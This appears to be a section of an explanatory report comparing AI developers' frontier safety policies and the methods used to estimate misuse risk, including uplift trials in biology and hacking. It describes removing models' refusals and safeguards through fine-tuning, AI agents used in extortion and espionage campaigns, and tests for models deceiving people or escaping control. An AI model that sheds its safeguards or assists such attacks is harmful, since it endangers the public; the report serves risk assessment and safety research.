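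Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or will soon have them, can make strong arguments for safety. It will then wait until its own efforts to reduce risk are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

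Suppose three companies have highly capable models. Anthropic and one competitor have strong safeguards in most areas, and the third has weak ones. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and one of its competitors has weak safeguards. This may well be the most likely situation, and the one where companies face the most pressure to lower their standards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but doesn't promise one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

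The definition also leaves out some dangerous models. A model that could help a novice make a known pathogen but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers wouldn't trigger either delay, though Anthropic would still have to keep up its existing protections for it.

Anthropic makes the delays conditional because of a collective action problem, but this is a stronger reason for building a dangerous model than for giving wide access to it. A company that stops training new models may fall behind and lose influence over how others behave. If it instead trains a model and limits who can use it, it loses revenue but can still study the model and keep up technically.

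### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

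OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed year as its baseline. OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change in deployment, which calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides with oversight from a board committee.

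According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements under its framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

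These conditions are stricter than simply allowing OpenAI to match its competitors. Public acknowledgement is especially useful because critics could then dispute the decision. But having stronger safeguards than the other developer is a weak requirement if that developer has published a dangerous model with no effective safeguards. The only serious limit is then OpenAI's own judgement that it isn't adding much risk. Anthropic would need approval from its board and trust if this kind of argument played a major role, but OpenAI's clause has no similar requirement.

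In 2026, OpenAI acted on the risk from its Astra model before it was sure the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. On August 18, it set out stronger monitoring and security, citing this preliminary evidence and the attack on Hugging Face. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

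OpenAI's approach is better than waiting for proof when tests are imperfect, because strong evidence may arrive only after the model is in wide use. A developer that waited for proof would have done nothing in August. But caution about a model's capabilities isn't enough if the company is vague about how well its safeguards must work. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's safeguard sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could describe its filters as adequate whether they stop 90% or 99.9% of dangerous requests, though the remaining risks would be very different.

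OpenAI may soon change this framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version, but OpenAI's September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 update. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document didn't replace the older one, which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach.

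### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta also have published frameworks. The descriptions here are of their 2025 texts, which either company may since have revised.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for abilities such as helping people carry out biological or cyber attacks. The company also sets lower alert thresholds for its tests so that it has warning before a model reaches a critical level, which is useful if abilities grow steadily between tests. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind writes a case for its safety, which a corporate governance body has to approve. The company warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar rules.

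Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from scenarios that could end in catastrophe. If a model would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and Meta couldn't reduce that risk for the planned form of release, Meta would stop development. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of added risk, because an ability people can already get elsewhere might not count.

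### The policies side by side

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | DeepSeek (December 2026, since removed from its site) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Ability to help make known or novel chemical and biological weapons; separate thresholds for autonomous AI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Level relative to existing models in four areas, then closeness to red lines | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario, or unique ability to enable it |
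| Total or added risk | Reports total risk; can use added risk to justify a decision | Added help, compared in biology with the tools of 2021 | Levels compare current models; red lines limit residual risk | Added harm from a model's help | Added risk, especially at the highest level |
| Open weights | No rule on publishing; security against theft | Publication can require a new assessment | Separate approval, with tests that leave out hosted guardrails | Security against theft | Risk judged in the planned form of release |
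| Uncertainty | Recommends a strong argument for safety instead of fixed tests | No set level of assurance for safeguards; acted on Astra before it was sure | Records uncertainty; requires a margin of unstated size for L3 weights | Alerts come before the critical level | No numerical margin |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 weights | Corporate governance body | Leadership team |
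| Room to depart from the limit | Doesn't commit to the industry recommendations; promises to delay depend on competitors | Can adjust safeguards if a competitor releases without comparable ones | Can publish L3 weights with a recorded margin | Adoption may depend on other companies | Can release once safeguards lower the risk enough |

### Firm promises and stated aims

A company can word a policy as a promise, an expectation or a hope, and the differences matter once the policy becomes difficult to follow. Anthropic is unusually open about these differences. It describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments". The company "will work toward" regular outside review of its Risk Reports, but requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for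 one.

Most of Anthropic's firm promises are about procedure. It will publish the reports, obtain the necessary approvals, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess whether the resulting decisions were good. The most important firm promise about safety is to maintain existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do, so it could follow every procedure, report that the danger was high, and continue.

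Procedural promises are still worth having because people can check whether they were kept. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that other rounds had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

DeepSeek's rules on weights are worded more firmly. The company cannot publish an L3 model's weights without a recorded margin, and it needs the committee's approval to publish an L2 model's. But it only has to "consider" releasing an L2 model in stages, and it can decide for itself how large a margin is enough. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards before release is also firm, but the company decides when they are adequate.

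Each of these commitments binds a company only as long as the company chooses to keep the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore have no time to object before Anthropic makes a decision under the new rule.

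## How is a model's added misuse risk estimated before release?

All of these policies rely on an estimate of harm that hasn't happened yet. Developers can measure how a model performs in tests, and sometimes what volunteers can do with its help. They then have to infer the risk of attacks and casualties from those results.

The full calculation has five parts: what the model can do, what a person can achieve with it, how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed, and how much harm would follow. Suppose people make N attempts a year, each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and a successful attack does an average amount of harm H. The expected harm is then N × p × H. The added risk is the difference between the world with the release (1) and the world without it (0):

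added risk = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

In the earlier example, a release raised the number of attempts from 50 to 60 a year and the success rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. If a successful attack killed 100 people on average, the release would raise expected deaths by 22 a year, from 50 to 72.

Tests and trials provide only indirect evidence about p, because nobody can let volunteers carry out a real attack. Estimates of N and H depend mostly on judgement. A developer's risk estimate can therefore be mostly guesswork even when its test scores are precise.

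### What the model can do

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, provide the easiest evidence to gather. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). Newer benchmarks test whether a model can do research as well as answer questions about it. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts on the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which require both biology and programming. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot successfully used to assemble DNA.

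Governments also run capability tests. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, an open model, as similar in hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier. This is a useful measure of how far one open model lagged, but to estimate risk from it, an assessor would also need to know what attackers could do with the closed model, how many more attackers could use the open one, and how much defenders had achieved in those four months.

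Testers also have to examine an open-weight model without its safeguards, because people who download the weights can drop the hosted filters and train away the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that further training can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that seemed safe, even when the person training it has no harmful purpose. No known safeguard survives enough further training, so developers can only hope to make safeguards harder to remove.

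Other people can also make a published model more capable. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the software built around a model can raise its abilities above those of the model alone. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to estimate how dangerous skilled users could make the model. It can test modified versions with current tools, but it needs a safety margin to account for tools that don't exist yet.

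### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

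OpenAI compared the results with o3's, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers rarely write down. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

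The comparison with open models addressed added risk more directly. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. But OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser.

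The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set written for professionals. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk detection.

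OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what was already possible. That seems reasonable for the models available that summer, but the comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training to make it more dangerous and didn't do the same for the rival open models, which probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

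Treating o3 as part of the baseline could also make the estimate of added risk too low. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most that an attacker might extract from the hosted model. If the hosted model's safeguards stopped most attackers, those attackers didn't already have o3's full abilities, and an open model equal to o3 would add more risk than the matching scores suggest.

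### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American developer, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 after a broader but less transparent assessment. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence:

- The company's own tests covered knowledge and practical ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also covered ordinary harmful requests, with text, image and audio inputs in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open models.
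- Four outside organisations tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might deceive people or escape control.
- The company also fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case abilities.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because it accepts images and audio. This was sensible, since two models with the same test score may not be equally useful to a novice working in a laboratory.

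Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for weapons or hacking ability, either with the model's refusals active or with them removed. It does report how well the model resists harmful requests. On one such test, Inkling scored 78.0%, against 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those scores are useful to a business that builds an app on Inkling, but they are little help in estimating the risk from an attacker who would train the refusals away.

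The card's general scores give some indirect support for the conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 82.7%. A model much weaker at general computing work probably isn't the most capable model at hacking. This inference is less safe in biology, where specialised knowledge matters more.

### Whether filtered knowledge stays out

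Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. If this protection lasts after someone downloads and retrains the model, a developer could reasonably publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Research since 2025 is encouraging but mixed. Casper and colleagues report that several teams have significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering training data, and that filtered models resist relearning harmful behaviour from small numbers of examples. Protection seems to last longer when developers remove material about a whole field of science, and works less well when they remove only a narrow topic or try to change a general tendency such as producing toxic text. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it removed many harmless documents.

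OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company cut several of its biology datasets roughly in half, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two performed about equally well in biology. However, a model may learn most of what it needs from the remaining half, so the result is evidence only against this mild form of filtering and doesn't rule out stronger forms, such as removing a subject entirely.

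A model can look up information it never learned. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the modified gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from the loss of its refusals and from web browsing. Filtering can't prevent a model from reading a paper that an attacker gives it, though it may leave the model less able to understand the paper or notice mistakes. OpenAI didn't test how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore by training the model further.

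Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. For now, a developer can treat filtering as a reason to expect lower risk, but should confirm that the risk is lower by testing the filtered model after fine-tuning and with access to a web browser.

### What novices achieve in a laboratory

A model may contain the information needed for a task without being able to help an inexperienced person do it. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps by giving it to some people and comparing their results with those of people who have only the baseline tools.

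Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without technical instruction on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids precisely, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

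The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models multiplying it by 2.6.

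The null result therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio is inside the confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative improvement they designed it to detect. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

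The trial rules out more when the improvement is measured in absolute terms. A rough calculation from the same counts gives an upper limit of about seven percentage points, far below the 22 points that Hong and colleagues had assumed. But seven points is still large compared with the limits a cautious developer might set, such as the maximum of 0.1 points of added risk per attempt in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, a trial would need more than 160,000 people in each group, so no realistic trial can directly confirm that a model stays under a limit that small.

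Other results from the trial suggest that the models gave some help:

- 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.
- People with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks.
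- When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of how these models affected these novices' performance. It makes a large average improvement at individual tasks unlikely, though not impossible. It doesn't cover people with more experience, or the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues had done for the participants.

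### Why the laboratory result may be out of date

The effect may have been small because text can't teach manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If manual skill is the main obstacle, better models may not help much either.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause of failure. Many people who had requested the right pieces of DNA had also requested wrong ones, which they then used. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials for assembling DNA. Because only 12 completed the task, most seemed to have failed at the laboratory work. However, only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

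The 12 successes were therefore 21% of the people who seemed to have a workable plan, but 41% of those who actually had one. Some of the others might have failed in the lab even with a workable plan. But choosing the pieces was a computational problem, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

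This reanalysis weakens the case for treating the trial as evidence about current models. It doesn't show how much uplift a new trial would find, because a person with a correct plan must still do all the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed, and also reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Large uplift requires accurate guidance, but a trial is needed to show whether novices can follow it.

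### Larger gains on a computer

Another study found much more uplift on work that needs no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

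Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer technology doesn't explain the difference. The kind of task is a more likely explanation, because a participant can sometimes copy a model's answer to a written question, but in the lab has to carry out its advice on living cells. One ratio compares accuracy and the other compares completed tasks, so 4.16 doesn't mean three times as much danger as 1.42.

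The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learned to use the models well might gain more. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written tasks. It is strong evidence that models help novices plan and solve problems, but weak evidence about whether novices can produce anything.

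Both studies used the internet as the baseline. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model also needs to know how much risk it adds beyond models people can already get. To measure this, Reflection ran a trial in November, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. Each novice wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements.

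Fewer Beam users than Kimi K3 users wrote a plan that scored any points, and the Beam users' best score was lower. This suggests that Beam adds little for novices who can already use Kimi K3. But the trial was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps beyond a web search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

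### How many people would try, and what would follow

A trial can show how much a model helps the participants, but not how many attackers resemble them. In his paper on profiling attackers, Zhang found that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers. He would have them specify the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

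These assumptions can matter more than the uplift. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a skilled team's from 10% to 12%. If 100 novices and two skilled teams try each year, the novices add 0.09 expected successes and the teams add 0.04. If only 20 novices try, they add 0.018, less than half as much as the teams. A developer that tested only novices would report a tenfold uplift but miss most of the added risk in the case with 20 novices.

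Past cyberattacks provide some evidence about who would try to use a model for hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. It also describes a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. These cases show that both kinds of attacker use AI, but not how many attacks would have happened without it. Biological attacks are so rare that analysts have no comparable record.

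Analysts then have to ask experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the Hong trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' laboratory skills. That is plausible, because novices aren't the only source of danger, and they face other obstacles besides laboratory work.

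The forecasts are not very reliable, though. Before seeing the results of the Hong trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. If they were that far off about an eight-week experiment, they could be much further off about outbreaks. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't show the estimates became more accurate.

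Most developers stop before this point and judge only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, but held that view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. The newer model's test results differed only modestly, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

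A judgement like this avoids invented numbers for attackers and deaths, but it still relies on assumptions, because someone has to decide which weaknesses would stop a real weapons project and which a determined team could work around.

### A risk model that produces a range

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to make such assumptions explicit. The network is a diagram of the factors that lead to harm, in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. Analysts can estimate these probabilities from test results, records of past attacks and expert judgment, then update a single part when better evidence arrives. The team applies the approach to phishing, where an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick someone into revealing a password or sending money. AI could help attackers send more messages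 and make them more convincing and personal, but it could also help defenders.

A much simpler network, with invented numbers, shows how the method produces a range. Suppose a convincing message fools 10% of the people who see it and a poor one fools 2%. With existing tools, half of the messages are convincing, and 20% of all messages get past the spam filter. The chance that a message works is:

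0.20 × (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.02) = 1.2%

The analyst then makes three estimates for the new model. In the low estimate, the model makes only a few more messages convincing, and defenders use it to improve their filters. In the high estimate, the model writes very well and also helps attackers evade the filters.

| | Existing tools | New model, low | New model, central | New model, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
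| Messages that are convincing | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Messages that get past the filter | 20% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Chance that a message works | 1.20% | 1.02% | 1.68% | 2.30% |
| Change from existing tools | | −0.18 points | +0.48 points | +1.10 points |

The central estimate is a 40% increase in the success rate, but the range includes a small decrease. The network also shows that the developer would learn more from testing filters than from another test of how well the model writes. If the analyst keeps the share of convincing messages at 80% and varies only the filter, the success rate runs from 1.26% to 2.10%. If the filter stays at 20% and only the share of convincing messages varies, the range is narrower, from 1.36% to 1.84%.

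The number of messages may matter more than the success rate per message. If attackers send a million messages with existing tools, 12,000 succeed. If the new model lets them send two million, 20,400 succeed in the low case and 33,600 in the central case. A model that slightly lowers the success rate could therefore still greatly increase the number of victims.

A range like this covers only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include. If attackers use the model to make convincing phone calls and the network doesn't include calls, the range will be too narrow. But because the network is explicit, a critic can at least see that calls are missing.

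### Which way the errors run

The table shows whether each of the main errors is likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimate of added risk |
|---|---|
| Attackers later find better tools or training than the tester used | Too low |
| The tester fine-tunes the new model but not the existing ones | Too high |
| The baseline includes a closed model that attackers can't fully use | Too low |
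| Written tests stand in for laboratory work | Too high for novices |
| Trial participants use old models, or use them badly | Too low for current models and practised users |
| The trial supplies a working laboratory and materials | Success rate too high; effect on uplift unclear |
| The trial includes only novices | Too low if skilled groups cause much of the risk |
| The analyst assumes that the number of attackers stays fixed | Too low if the release attracts more |
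| The analyst leaves out improvements in defence | Too high |
| The trial has few participants or few successes | Could be either |

These errors multiply when an analyst combines the estimates. Suppose the estimates of attempts, success rate and harm could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the expected harm is wrong by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and a factor of about three is a more reasonable allowance. But they may not be independent. For example, an analyst who underestimates how easy a model is to use will probably underestimate both how many people try to misuse it and how often they succeed.

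## Why do experts disagree about the estimates?

Experts who have read the same trials and test results still give very different estimates of misuse risk. Some disagree about facts, such as what stops a novice from making a virus. Others disagree about which evidence to believe, how to weigh a rare disaster against everyday benefits, or whether to trust a company's assessment of its own product. More research would resolve only some of these disagreements.

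### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, though most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030.

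The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 people and also asked them to predict the results of the Hong laboratory trial. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two figures mean five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Among the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results, the middle half of the forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. All these figures include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the risk is misuse.

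The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. By the time of the second one, a model had already passed the virology test that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median was still 0.3%. The second question was also broader, because it counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The groups had different mixes of experts and forecasters, which may explain some of the gap. People may also find a milestone more alarming in advance than after a model has passed it without obvious consequences. Either way, a developer shouldn't treat the 1.5% as a measured effect of passing the test.

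Different assumptions about severity also widen the range of estimates. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Someone who accepted the same probabilities but expected 100,000 deaths per epidemic would estimate only 850 more deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed GovAI's work and gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

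### What a biological attacker lacks

Much of the disagreement about biology is over tacit knowledge. If attackers mainly lack practical skill or materials, a model that gives them better information won't help much. The Hong trial's null result supports this view. Others think a good model can replace some of that skill by working out what went wrong and suggesting the next step. The reanalysis of the trial gives their view some support, because many participants had failed at planning, which newer models do better.

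Two experts can agree that a model plans attacks perfectly and still disagree by a factor of ten about the danger, because they disagree about how much it helps in the laboratory. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made every plan workable would raise the overall chance only to 1%. If the model also coached people so well that half of them succeeded in the laboratory, the overall chance would be 10%.

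Laboratory experience doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. The virologists' median forecast for the Hong trial was that 30% of novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The experienced forecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference may be partly chance. People who have done a procedure for years may also forget how hard it was to learn.

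Access to materials is a separate obstacle that governments can strengthen. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with two measures in place. Companies would keep their best models' weights closed and protect the models against tricks that defeat safeguards, and sellers of synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. The survey's summary gives only the combined effect, so screening alone might achieve much less. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model gives up the first measure and can't count on the full reduction.

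### Whether to believe the tests or the trial

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. People who share this view give more weight to a high test score than to a trial that finds no effect, especially if the trial used models that are now old.

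The best reply is that a high score on a written test doesn't show danger either, whereas the trial measured what people did. For novices using the models of mid-2025, the trial should count for more than the test scores. For today's models, it makes sense to start from the trial's result and adjust upwards for the mistakes that newer models no longer make, though nobody knows how large that adjustment should be.

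Forecasters reacted differently to the same result. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The institute also asked them to forecast the risk if a future trial found that half of the novices with AI succeeded. Their median forecast was then 1.3%, about four times the original 0.3%. That increase is much smaller than the 200-fold gap between the lower and upper quartiles in the first round, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about other questions, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic.

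### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic had to weigh such mixed evidence in November 2026, when it released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and hacking, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher weapons threshold, CB-2. Such judgements had been getting harder. In June, the company had put Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

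*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for the new model. Teams used it on long research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of its small variations on existing work.

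These results support Anthropic's conclusion. A model can save weeks of reading and calculation without having the judgement of the rare specialist it would need to replace. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence because the participants were guessing how they would have done without the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that the model was below the threshold but objected to how Anthropic decides. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes", because the company gathers data and then makes an overall judgement without saying which result would have changed it. If the next model's reports scored 4 out of 10 and would take 25 days to reproduce, Anthropic could call this another modest improvement, and no outsider could show that it had broken its own rule. Anthropic's best defence is that a fixed score could soon be out of date.

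He also doubts that the method will predict a sudden change. Someone may find a way around the model's poor judgement, perhaps by combining the model with better tools, and a model that scored 3 could then become much more useful without new training.

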